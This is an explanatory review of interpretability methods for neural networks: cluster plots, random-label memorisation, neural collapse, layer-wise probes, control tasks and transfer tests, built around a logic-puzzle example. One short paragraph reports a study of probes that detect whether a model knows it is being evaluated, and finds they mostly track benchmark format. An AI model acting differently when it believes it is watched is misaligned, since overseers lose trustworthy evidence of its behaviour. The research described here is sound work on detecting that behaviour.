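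The average of a puzzle's input embeddings is a slightly stronger baseline because it also captures similarities between words. The measurement is worth repeating for both baselines without neighbours from the same template.

The strongest test uses puzzles that have exactly the same words but follow different rules. For example:

- "If the light is red, the gate is not open. The light is red. Is the gate open?"
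- "If the gate is open, the light is not red. The light is red. Is the gate open?"

The first puzzle uses modus ponens, which goes from "if A, then B" and A to B. The second uses modus tollens, which goes from "if A, then B" and not-B to not-A. Both puzzles have the same number of words and the answer "no", so neither length nor answer can explain a difference between the hidden states. The full set should also include puzzles that ask about the light, because otherwise "if the gate" would always indicate modus tollens.

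The set also needs puzzles with the same rule and different words. "Whenever the violinist is ill, the concert does not go ahead. The violinist is ill. Does the concert go ahead?" follows the same rule as the first puzzle above and has the same answer. Each puzzle $i$ then has one partner with the same rule and one with the same words, and the researcher can count how often the first is closer:

$$s = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\, \|h_i - h_i^{\text{rule}}\| < \|h_i - h_i^{\text{words}}\| \,\right].$$

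The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. $s$ is close to 0 when surface features dominate the hidden states and close to 1 when the rule dominates. An increase from 0.05 at layer 1 to 0.80 at layer 12 would be good evidence of a shift from surface to rule, provided that $s$ stays low at every layer of the untrained copies. A low $s$ does not rule out abstraction, because the abstraction may occupy only a few dimensions.

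*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) uses a similar crossed design to test whether probes can detect that a model is being evaluated. Evaluation prompts usually look like benchmark questions, so the researchers varied context and format separately, giving four combinations. The probes largely responded to the benchmark format, and failed when that format appeared in a different context. Data in which context and format always occurred together could not have shown this.

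### What each outcome would mean

Suppose the researcher measures label agreement for the three logic rules in three ways, using word counts, the layer 12 hidden states of an untrained network, and the layer 12 hidden states of a trained network. Chance agreement is 0.33.

| Word counts | Untrained network | Trained network | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.95 | Wording could explain nearly all of the grouping |
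| 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.95 | The puzzles differ in something word counts miss, such as word order |
| 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.95 | Training produced the grouping, and vocabulary does not explain it |
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.40 | Training reduced a grouping that was present in the input |

The first row doesn't prove that the trained network relies on wording, because it could also have learned the rule without the data showing it. Even when trained and untrained networks have similar agreement, they may get it from different neighbours. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) compares which inputs lie close together in different networks. Random networks with different architectures had an average overlap of about 0.54, but pretrained and random networks overlapped by only 0.09 to 0.28, so training rearranges most neighbourhoods.

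The third row is the most encouraging result, but a network can produce it by learning a shortcut. Birchfield trained a second cat-and-car classifier after adding a small white square to the corner of every car image in the training data. It scored 98% on test images with the square and 63% without it. A map of its features for the images with the square would probably show two clear clusters, and a map from an untrained copy probably would not. The network would pass the random-weight control because it learned during training to look for the square.

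Comparing a trained network with an untrained one also cannot show whether the trained network learned a general rule or memorised its training examples, since the untrained network has done neither. A network trained on random labels is a better comparison for that question because it has no general rule to learn.

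## Whether clusters tell memorising from generalising

Suppose a researcher shuffles the rule labels of the 600 puzzles and trains a transformer to predict the shuffled labels. The labels no longer depend on anything in the puzzles, so the network can reach a perfect training score only by memorising. A t-SNE plot of its last layer, coloured by the shuffled labels, would probably still show three clusters.

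This follows from how a network chooses an answer. The last step of a classifier computes a score for each label $k$ from the final hidden state $h$,

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k,$$

and picks the label with the highest score. (A language model picks its next word in much the same way.) Two labels have equal scores along a flat boundary. If the network gets every training puzzle right, the hidden states for each label must therefore lie in a region of their own, whether the network has learned a rule or memorised 600 arbitrary answers.

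### Random labels and neural collapse

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that neural networks easily fit random labels. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. A network with about 1.6 million parameters reached 100% training accuracy both times. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the correct labels and 9.78%, about chance, after training on the random ones. A larger network learned 95.2% of a million random labels in 1,000 classes.

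So a perfect training score is not evidence of generalisation, and neither is the separation it requires. The experiment doesn't show that networks also memorise when the labels make sense. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) interprets the result as meaning that the range of functions these networks can learn is not simple, even though they generalise well on natural data. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks fitted every label and still did better than chance on test images.

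If training continues after the network gets every training example right, the separation often becomes extreme. The final hidden states of each class shrink towards a single point, a phenomenon that Papyan, Han and Donoho named neural collapse in 2020. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measure it by dividing the spread within classes by the spread between them:

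$$V = \frac{\text{average of } \|h_i - \mu_{y_i}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|\mu_k - \mu\|^2}.$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the average hidden state of class $k$, $y_i$ is the class of example $i$, and $\mu$ is the average of the class averages. If hidden states are typically 1 away from their class average, and the class averages are 3 away from $\mu$, then $V = 1/9$, or about 0.11. If hidden states are instead typically 0.1 away from their class average, $V$ falls to about 0.001. A t-SNE map could show the same clusters in both cases, because t-SNE evens out differences in density.

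Neural collapse doesn't need meaningful labels. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) explains why with a simplified model, which assumes the earlier layers can give each training example any final hidden state. In every optimal arrangement, each class occupies one point and the angles between classes are all equal, which for three classes means 120 degrees. The inputs don't appear in this model, so the result holds whether or not the labels suit them. The paper also reports that real networks with enough parameters still collapse when trained on random labels.

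Hui and colleagues looked for the same collapse on test images, using several image networks and five datasets. $V$ often came close to zero on the training images, but it was never negligible on the test images. When they increased the training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, $V$ rose on the training images and fell on the test images. The networks trained on the least data, which generalised worst, therefore had the tightest training clusters.

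Collapse can also discard useful information. Suppose a network learns to tell animals from objects and maps every picture to one of two points. Each point then stands for five of the original ten classes, so nobody could recover those classes from the hidden states with more than 20% accuracy. In a milder case, Hui and colleagues trained networks on two broad classes and then retrained them on finer ones. The more collapsed a network was before retraining, the worse it did on the new task.

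*Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges* (2023) points out that test accuracy can also keep improving while the classes collapse, although no rigorous theory explains why. In *Memorization-Dilation* (2022), Nguyen, Levie and Lienen report that memorising mislabelled examples loosens the collapse. Tight training clusters are therefore not a reliable sign of either memorisation or generalisation, even when we measure them in the original space.

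### Networks that memorise and generalise at once

In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) designed an experiment that separates memorising from generalising inside one network. They randomly reassigned some of the training labels in CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, and trained several image networks until they fitted more than 99% of the labels or had made 1,000 passes (epochs) through the data. The paper's main results come from VGG-16, a convolutional network rather than a transformer.

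They then drew UMAP maps of the final layer for a network with half of its labels reassigned. They did this before training, at the epoch with the best test accuracy, and at the end. For the mislabelled images, they used either the label from training or the true class:

| Training images | Grouped by | Best epoch | Final epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled | True class | Separate | Separate |
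| Mislabelled | Training label | Mixed | Separate |
| Mislabelled | True class | Separate | Mixed |

At the best epoch, test images formed separate classes, and the network grouped even the mislabelled training images by what they showed, although training had pushed it towards their arbitrary labels. By the final epoch, it had regrouped the mislabelled images by those labels. A researcher who plotted only the training images from that epoch, coloured by the labels used in training, would see clean clusters throughout and could not tell which half the network had memorised.

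To compare layers, the team used a measure called manifold capacity. Take $P$ classes, assign each class at random to one of two sides, and ask whether a flat boundary can separate the sides. With enough dimensions it nearly always can. If $N$ is the number of dimensions at which it succeeds half of the time, the capacity is

$$\alpha = \frac{P}{N}.$$

High capacity means the classes are easy to separate. The team used 100 classes with 50 images each, for which the theoretical minimum is 0.04. At that capacity, separating the classes takes 2,500 dimensions, as many as if the images had nothing in common. At a capacity of 0.1, it would take only 1,000.

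At the best epoch, capacity for the true classes rose with depth for both mislabelled and test images, while capacity for the wrong labels stayed near the minimum. By the final epoch, capacity for the wrong labels had risen sharply, but only in the last few layers, where capacity for the mislabelled images' true classes had dropped. The earlier layers had hardly changed and still grouped the mislabelled images by their true classes.

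If memorisation happens in the late layers, undoing their training should reverse it. The team restored the last convolutional layer of the fully trained network to its weights from an earlier epoch and left the other layers unchanged. The resulting network reached more than 90% of the best test-image accuracy seen at any point in training.

Stephenson and colleagues also explain why the network learned the true classes first. At the start of training, the labels affect the weight from unit $\beta$ in the second-to-last layer to class $c$ mainly through the average

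$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i:\, y_i = c} \left( \phi_\beta(x_i) - \bar{\phi}_\beta \right),$$

where $\phi_\beta(x_i)$ is the unit's activity for image $i$ and $\bar{\phi}_\beta$ is its average over all images. Say a unit responds to fur, with an activity of 1.0 for cats and 0.2 on average. If the images labelled "cat" really are cats, each contributes 0.8 and the contributions add up. If the label is random, the images that carry it are a random sample, so their contributions largely cancel out. The wrong labels start to matter only later, once the network has learned most of what the correctly labelled images have in common.

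### Where language models memorise

In these image networks, the early layers hold features that generalise, and the memorised labels appear in the final layers. This is nearly the opposite of the idea that early layers memorise and later layers abstract. The pattern is more complicated in transformers that process text.

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, changed 15% of the training labels in 12 text classification tasks, including sentiment, topics and whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned four pretrained 12-layer language models on the altered labels and, separately, on the correct ones. They swapped layers between the two versions of each model and counted how often the model stopped giving the memorised wrong labels.

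For most combinations of model and task, swapping a single layer never made the model forget more than 15% of the wrong labels. In the two tasks Dankers and Titov examined most closely, they had to change 7 to 10 of the 12 layers to undo the memorisation fully. Early layers mattered most overall, and replacing the bottom six usually worked better than replacing the top six. To test the method, they allowed only two known layers to learn the wrong labels, and swapping identified those layers almost every time.

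To see how the hidden states change, they followed mislabelled examples along the line between two classes. Let $c_b$ be the average hidden state of the example's true class and $c_a$ that of its assigned class. The example's position is

$$t = \frac{(c_a - h) \cdot (c_a - c_b)}{\|c_a - c_b\|^2},$$

which is 1 level with its true class and 0 level with its assigned class. With $c_b = (0, 0)$, $c_a = (4, 0)$ and $h = (3, 2)$, $t$ is 0.25, so the example has covered three quarters of the distance. In the language models, mislabelled examples drifted gradually from one class to the other, starting in the first layers. A row of maps could make this drift look sudden, since t-SNE tends to break continuous variation into islands.

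Mislabelled examples tended to cross the midpoint at deeper layers on tasks where the model generalised better, with a rank correlation of 0.75 across all models and tasks. The tasks with early crossings included judging whether one sentence follows from another, which is probably the closest of the 12 tasks to the logic puzzles.

*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) found a later and sharper transition in small transformers trained from scratch. One four-layer model learned to add four-digit numbers from 40,000 examples, 5% of which were labelled with wrong answers. By step 4,000 it gave the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums, and it began to memorise the wrong answers only after step 5,000.

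The network memorised wrong answers by building on its general method rather than replacing it, and it still computed the correct answers along the way. Predictions read directly from the hidden states at layer 2 matched the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10% of the time. At layer 3, the figures were about 0% and 100%. In a second task, about relationships between people, removing an intermediate step of the correct reasoning also made the memorised answers less likely.

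### General-purpose features in the middle

If late layers hold much of what is specific to the required output, the most general hidden states may be in the middle layers. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested this by using each layer's hidden states for 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often around halfway through the network.

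They attribute this to training that predicts the next item in a sequence. Four image transformers trained without this objective improved up to the last layer, while one trained to predict patches of an image in order performed best in its middle layers. One such image model is weak evidence, but the explanation makes sense because a last layer specialised for predicting the next word may drop information that other tasks need.

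Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, also point to the middle layers. They estimated intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which hidden states vary around a given point. In $d$ dimensions, the number of neighbours within distance $r$ grows in proportion to $r^d$. The distance that takes in twice as many neighbours is therefore larger by a factor of

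$$\frac{r_{2k}}{r_k} \approx 2^{1/d}.$$

That is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten, so the ratios between neighbour distances reveal the dimension.

The team measured five language models with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The intrinsic dimension of these states was only in the tens, but with a clear peak from about layer 7 to layer 20 in four models and from layer 17 to layer 23 in the fifth. The peak did not appear in an untrained model or when the trained models read shuffled words. Around the peak, classifiers got worse at recovering a sentence's length and wording from the hidden states, while classifiers for grammar and meaning reached or approached their best performance. Classifiers for sentiment and toxic language also levelled off there.

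This is good evidence that a more abstract phase begins in the middle layers, though it doesn't establish that the high intrinsic dimension causes that phase. It also suggests a problem for layer-wise plots, because when the intrinsic dimension is high, a point's neighbours are all at similar distances, which a two-dimensional map represents badly. A t-SNE map could therefore look least organised in the layers where the hidden states are most abstract, and show the clearest clusters near the output, where the network forms its prediction.

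### Reconciling the findings on depth

The studies disagree about memorisation partly because they measured different things. Stephenson and colleagues looked for the layers where wrong labels become visible in the hidden states. Dankers and Titov used swaps to find the layers where a change can stop wrong labels from appearing. Both results could be true of the same network if a mislabelled example drifts a little in every layer. The wrong label would then become visible late but be easiest to prevent early, before the example has moved far.

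The training also differed. Dankers and Titov started with pretrained language models, whereas Stephenson and colleagues and Du and colleagues started from random weights. The late transition in Du and colleagues' transformers suggests that the choice between transformers and convolutional networks does not fully explain the different results. Their addition model generalised almost perfectly, which fits Dankers and Titov's finding that memorisation goes deeper when a model generalises well. But the studies differ in too many ways to show which factor matters most.

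Changing the labels also produces only one kind of memorisation. According to Dankers and Titov's review, research on text memorised word for word mostly locates memorisation in the lower layers, and studies of memorised facts disagree.

Broadly, early layers in language models hold more surface features, middle layers hold the most reusable ones, and late layers turn these into a particular output, which may be a memorised answer. The evidence above does not support a general progression from memorising in early layers to abstraction in later ones.

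### Held-out inputs and a random-label twin

A researcher who trains the network can do much better than plotting one set of inputs after training:

1. Before training, set aside some puzzles, ideally with templates that don't occur in the training set.
2. Train a twin with the same architecture, starting weights and puzzles, but with shuffled labels.
3. Save both networks before training, at the best held-out accuracy, at the end, and at several points in between.
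4. For each saved copy and layer, plot the training and held-out puzzles in separate panels.

Since t-SNE can't add new points to a finished map, it makes sense to fit one map to both sets and then display them separately. The comparison should again rest on label agreement in the original space, except that the $k$ nearest neighbours $N(j)$ of each held-out puzzle $j$ now come from the training set. For $m$ held-out puzzles, the agreement is

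$$A = \frac{1}{mk} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \sum_{i \in N(j)} \mathbf{1}[\text{rule}_i = \text{rule}_j].$$

If the original network has learned something that carries over to new puzzles, $A$ should be well above the chance level of 0.33 and above the twin's. In the last layer, both networks should show clusters for the training puzzles when the points are coloured by the labels each network was trained on, so those clusters can't show whether a network generalises.

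The twin may still group some puzzles by their true rule. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that pre-training on random labels can help a network learn a later task, but that specialisation in the later layers can also hinder it. Wei and colleagues describe work in which networks were trained on random labels with slightly altered copies of the inputs, and their hidden states came to reflect the true classes better than before training. If both networks start from a pretrained language model, the early layers may group puzzles by rule in both, so the relevant evidence is how the networks differ.

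The twin must also fit its labels about as well as the original fits the correct ones. Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues show why this needs checking (*Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks*, 2019). They mapped the hidden units of small networks throughout training, with one dot per unit at each epoch instead of one per input. Across eight ways of training a digit classifier, including with random labels and random pixels, the spread of the map had a rank correlation of -0.98 with the gap between training and validation loss.

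That is an impressive result for a map, and it held up (-0.95) using only training images. But the gap for the random-label network was just 0.15. With the usual cross-entropy loss and ten classes, a network that had fully memorised random labels would have a gap of at least about 2.3. This network had probably memorised very little, so it is a poor example of memorisation.

Changing only a few labels is a useful alternative, because the same network then has to both generalise and memorise. Wei and colleagues describe a measure by Nguyen and colleagues that suits this design. It is the distance between a mislabelled example's final hidden state and the average for unseen examples of its class. If this distance grows during training while the correctly labelled puzzles stay near their own average, the network is probably memorising the mislabelled ones. The measure applies only when the classes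 are close to collapse.

A single saved copy of a network can mislead, so it matters to save several during training. In Stephenson and colleagues' network, the mislabelled images moved from one grouping to the other between the best epoch and the last. The order of memorising and generalising also varies, and some networks that learn modular addition memorise first and generalise much later.

Researchers usually can't tell which puzzles were in an existing language model's training data. Newly written puzzles solve part of this problem, because their clusters can't come from memorised answers to those exact puzzles. But the model may have seen thousands of similar ones.

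### When held-out inputs also cluster

Clusters of held-out puzzles rule out the simplest kind of memorisation, in which the network only stores an answer for each training puzzle. In the last layer, however, these clusters provide little information beyond the test score. A network that correctly identifies the rule for 95% of new puzzles must already separate most of them by rule in its final hidden states. Plots of held-out puzzles in earlier layers are more informative, because the test score doesn't determine what they look like.

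New inputs can also form clusters when the network gets them wrong. Hui and colleagues point out that a network could map every test input to one of a few points and still choose the point at random. The plot's colours must therefore show the answer the true rule gives, not the network's answer.

A network can produce clusters that match the true rule without having learned it. It may rely on a surface feature that the training and held-out puzzles share, in which case using held-out puzzles does not help detect the problem. Or it may have memorised many training puzzles and place each new one near those it resembles, which generalises only to puzzles that look like the old ones. If every held-out puzzle about trains closely resembles a training puzzle, a network that compares puzzles in this way and one that has learned the rule can produce the same plot.

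## Adding probes and testing whether they transfer

Probes are small classifiers trained to predict a property from hidden states. They can help distinguish a network that has learned a rule from one that only matches new puzzles to similar old ones. Suppose we train a probe to identify the three rules in puzzles about trains. If it can then identify them in puzzles about violins, the hidden states must represent the rules similarly for both themes, which simple resemblance between puzzles would not explain.

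### Training a probe at every layer

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of several image networks. For layer $k$, the probe turns a hidden state $h$ into a probability for each label:

$$f_k(h) = \text{softmax}(W_k h + b_k).$$

The softmax function rescales the scores so that they are positive and sum to 1. For the logic puzzles, the procedure would be:

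1. Freeze the network and save each puzzle's hidden state after layer $k$.
2. Split the puzzles into a training set and a test set.
3. Adjust $W_k$ and $b_k$ so that the training puzzles' correct rules get high probabilities.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on the test puzzles, then repeat with a new probe at the next layer.

The test set is essential. With three rules and 768 coordinates, the probe has 2,304 weights. If it trains on 400 puzzles, it can almost certainly get all 400 right even with shuffled labels, because a flat boundary can nearly always split 400 points in 768 dimensions into any two groups.

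A probe uses the full hidden state, so it can find a rule that accounts for only a small part of the variation and doesn't show up as separate clusters in a t-SNE plot. Its accuracy can also be compared between layers 6 and 7, unlike the gaps between clusters in two separate plots.

A probe's accuracy measures how easily a linear classifier can read the information in a layer, not how much information there is. Alain and Bengio point out that a layer can't add information about the input, since it computes everything from the layer before. Yet in ResNet-50, an image network with 1,000 classes, their probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output. Even with random, untrained weights, a network's layers cut the probes' error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. For a single token in a transformer, accuracy can also rise because attention has brought in information from other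 tokens.

The curve can have a different shape for each property. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer transformer on random legal games of Othello. Probes for the contents of each square became more accurate with depth. But when the team used sparse autoencoders instead of probes to look for features that track whether a piece is safe from being flipped, they found most of them in layers 2 to 4.

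In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) compared levels of abstraction in the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B. Probe accuracy peaked in layers 2 to 7 for properties of single objects, layers 8 to 12 for relations between two objects, and layers 10 to 15 for four-object analogies, so the more abstract the target, the later the peak. In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, however, accuracy for relations and analogies peaked around layers 12 to 16, dropped, and peaked again around layers 25 to 33. A figure that shows only a few layers of a large model could therefore suggest a rise or a fall, depending on which layers the researcher picked.

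### Control tasks

A probe might identify the rule of 97% of test puzzles because the hidden states represent the rule, or because they represent only the template and the probe has learned which rule goes with which template. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself.

They probed ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and keeps it everywhere. Every "dog" might count as an adverb, for example. ELMo has no reason to represent these arbitrary labels, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the control labels:

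| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

On the real labels, the three probes are almost equally accurate. But the large nonlinear probe also learned nearly all the arbitrary labels, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Some of its errors also suggest that it inferred labels from simpler cues instead of reading them directly from ELMo's representations. It often labelled the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, probably because the word was part of a name and ended in "s".

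Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe predict their part of speech. A small fall in accuracy from one layer to the next can therefore hide a shift away from surface features.

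For the logic puzzles, a similar control would give each of thirty templates a random rule, shared by all its puzzles. If the probe scored 97% on the real rules and 95% on the random ones, it could be memorising templates. Testing on new templates prevents this, because their random rules can't be predicted.

Selectivity is only a rough guide. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) identifies parts of speech by prompting the language model. Its method scored 74% on a control task, about 20 points below its score on the real labels. By that measure, it would be the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other results suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers supports this doubt because control accuracy also depends on how easily a probe can recognise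 words from the hidden states.

### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is close to zero when the probe confidently predicts the correct label.

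In the online version of this method, Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, use them to send the next block, and repeat. With $K$ possible labels and blocks that end at $t_1, \dots, t_S$, the total cost is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(y_j \mid h_j),$$

where $p_i$ is the probe after training on the first $t_i$ labels.

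Suppose we send the labels for 600 puzzles in blocks of 75, 75, 150 and 300. The first block takes $75 \log_2 3 \approx 119$ bits. If the probe at one layer gives the correct rule a probability of 0.9 from the second block on, the remaining labels take about 0.15 bits each, and the total is about 199 bits. If the probabilities at another layer are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 for the three later blocks, the total is about 374 bits. The final probes do equally well, but the probe at the other layer needed far more examples to reach 0.9.

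Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that had two large hidden layers. Code lengths are in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Code length, real | Code length, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the arbitrary labels than on the real ones, but the arbitrary labels needed a much longer code. Code length also separated trained from untrained networks better than accuracy did. In a second set of part-of-speech experiments, probes on the first layer scored 97.8% for the trained ELMo and 95.7% for a version with random weights above the word vectors, but the code for the random version was 53% longer.

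A short code shows that the labels follow a strong, simple pattern in the hidden states, but the pattern may be superficial, such as the difference in vocabulary between maths problems and trivia questions.

### Controls in recent work

Control tasks remain a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, recommends comparing a probe's accuracy on the original task with its accuracy on a control task. Newer studies tailor the control to the surface feature that a probe is most likely to exploit.

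In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover the correct answer when researchers insert them into another run. States from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in one language model and 0.26 in another. Researchers working with logic puzzles could similarly shuffle the rules among puzzles of the same length.

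*Refit the Probe* (2026) probes networks that keep track of a changing state, such as whether a sequence so far contains an odd or even number of ones. As a control, it replaces each sequence's labels with the full series of labels from another sequence. On the odd-or-even task, the control probes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the 50% baseline, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. This rules out overfitting and position in the sequence as explanations for the high score.

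Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, describe a case where the controls undermined the original result. The team wanted to find out how language models represent abstract categories, such as the fact that a Labradoodle is a dog. They trained models to predict properties of words, as rated or listed by people, from BERT's input embeddings. They then repeated this with shuffled properties. To find the highest score each dataset allowed, they also predicted the properties from themselves:

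| Dataset | Real properties | Highest possible | Shuffled properties | Highest possible, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

The first two rows are F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted properties that are right with the share of actual properties the model finds. The third is a rank correlation. The real scores are about 2.5 to 3 times as high as the shuffled ones, although Abdelhalim and colleagues describe them as nearly the same. The embeddings therefore probably contain some information about the properties. But the score of 0.30 for shuffled properties shows that the structure of a dataset can produce a respectable result even when the properties are assigned meaninglessly.

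In a more specific control, the team replaced the correct categories in the McRae data with random ones and left the other properties alone. The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23, so the overall score was poor evidence about categories, which were the focus of the study. The drop may be small partly because categories are only some of the properties, so scoring them separately would make sense.

### Four clusters, two arrangements

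Even a selective probe with a short code can miss the difference between clusters and abstraction. Consider the red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles from the definition of abstraction. Let $s$ be 1 for squares and $-1$ for circles, and let $c$ be 1 for red and $-1$ for blue. Place the centre of each cluster at

$$\mu = (s,\; c,\; k\,s\,c).$$

The first coordinate encodes shape and the second encodes colour. The third depends on the combination, and $k$ sets how much it matters.

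When $k = 0$, the centres are the corners of a square. The arrow from red circles to red squares is $u_{\text{red}} = (2, 0, 0)$, and the arrow from blue circles to blue squares is the same. A probe trained only on red shapes separates circles from squares using the first coordinate, which works equally well for blue shapes.

When $k = 1$, the centres are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, all about 2.83 apart:

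- red squares at $(1, 1, 1)$
- red circles at $(-1, 1, -1)$
- blue squares at $(1, -1, -1)$
- blue circles at $(-1, -1, 1)$

Now $u_{\text{red}} = (2, 0, 2)$ and $u_{\text{blue}} = (2, 0, -2)$. Their dot product is $4 - 4 = 0$, so they are at right angles. A probe trained on red shapes adds the first and third coordinates, which gives 2 for red squares and $-2$ for red circles. Blue squares and blue circles both give 0, which is on the boundary, so the probe cannot distinguish them.

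For other values of $k$, the cosine between the two arrows is $\alpha = (1 - k^2)/(1 + k^2)$. Yang and colleagues' formula for the probe's error then gives the following accuracies, if the points in each cluster have a standard deviation of 0.25 in every direction:

| $k$ | $\alpha$ | Trained on both colours | Trained on red, tested on blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (square) | 1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
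| 0.5 | 0.60 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | over 99.9% | 87% |
| 1 (tetrahedron) | 0 | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 1.25 | −0.22 | over 99.9% | 8% |

A probe trained on both colours uses the first coordinate and is nearly perfect in every row, so ordinary test accuracy can't distinguish the square from the tetrahedron. Four islands on a t-SNE map can't distinguish them either. Four points on a flat surface can't all be the same distance apart, so t-SNE has to distort the tetrahedron and may well place its four islands in a rough square.

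We would expect the tetrahedron if a network stored the four combinations as unrelated items. In that arrangement, a linear probe can split the clusters into any two pairs, including the arbitrary split that groups red squares with blue circles. In the square, those two pairs lie on opposite diagonals, so no flat boundary separates them.

### Cross-condition generalisation

Training on one colour and testing on another is an example of a method that Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, used to study neurons. They call the result cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP). Let each split in a set $\mathcal{S}$ divide the conditions into training conditions $A$ and test conditions $B$, with every value of the property in both. If $f_A$ is the probe trained on $A$, then

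$$\text{CCGP} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{(A, B) \in \mathcal{S}} \text{accuracy of } f_A \text{ on } B.$$

An ordinary probing test takes its training and test examples from the same conditions, so the probe has to generalise only to new examples. In a transfer test, it also has to generalise to new conditions.

For the shape probe, one split uses red shapes for training and blue shapes for testing, and another does the reverse. Training on red squares and blue circles would be a mistake, because the probe could then learn colour instead of shape.

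If the 600 puzzles cover five themes, with 40 puzzles for each combination of theme and rule, a researcher can train a probe on four themes (480 puzzles) and test it on the fifth (120 puzzles), then repeat for each theme. With three rules, chance accuracy is one third. Kazemian, Xu and colleagues go further by using separate rules for training and testing their cellular-automaton probes.

The parallelism score measures the geometry directly. For two contexts, it is the same as Yang and colleagues' $\alpha$. With $m$ contexts, a researcher can compute the arrow between two rules in each context and average the cosines over all pairs of contexts:

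$$P = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{a < b} \frac{u_a \cdot u_b}{\|u_a\| \, \|u_b\|}.$$

Noise pulls this score towards zero. Suppose the true arrows for two themes are identical and have length 5, and each of the 768 coordinates varies with a standard deviation of 1. Estimating an arrow from 40 puzzles per rule adds about $768 \times 2/40 = 38$ to its squared length of 25, so the measured cosine is only about $25/63 = 0.4$. A probe using one of these noisy arrows would still be about 94% accurate on the other theme, so it makes sense to report both measures.

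Conversely, a probe can fail to transfer even when $\alpha$ is 1. In the square arrangement, suppose both blue clusters move 3 units along the shape axis. The arrows stay parallel, so $\alpha$ is still 1, but a probe trained on red shapes now labels almost every blue shape as a square and is right half the time. Subtracting each colour's average before probing solves this, as long as both colours have the same mix of shapes.

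Accuracy well below chance also indicates structure. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, a classifier learned to tell from people's brain activity whether their own position on a screen was left or right. When tested on the position of prey instead, its accuracy was 0.73 for prey they had chosen to chase and 0.32 for prey they had not. Both results were far from what shuffled labels produced. The brain activity encoded the unchosen prey's position along a similar axis, but with left and right reversed.

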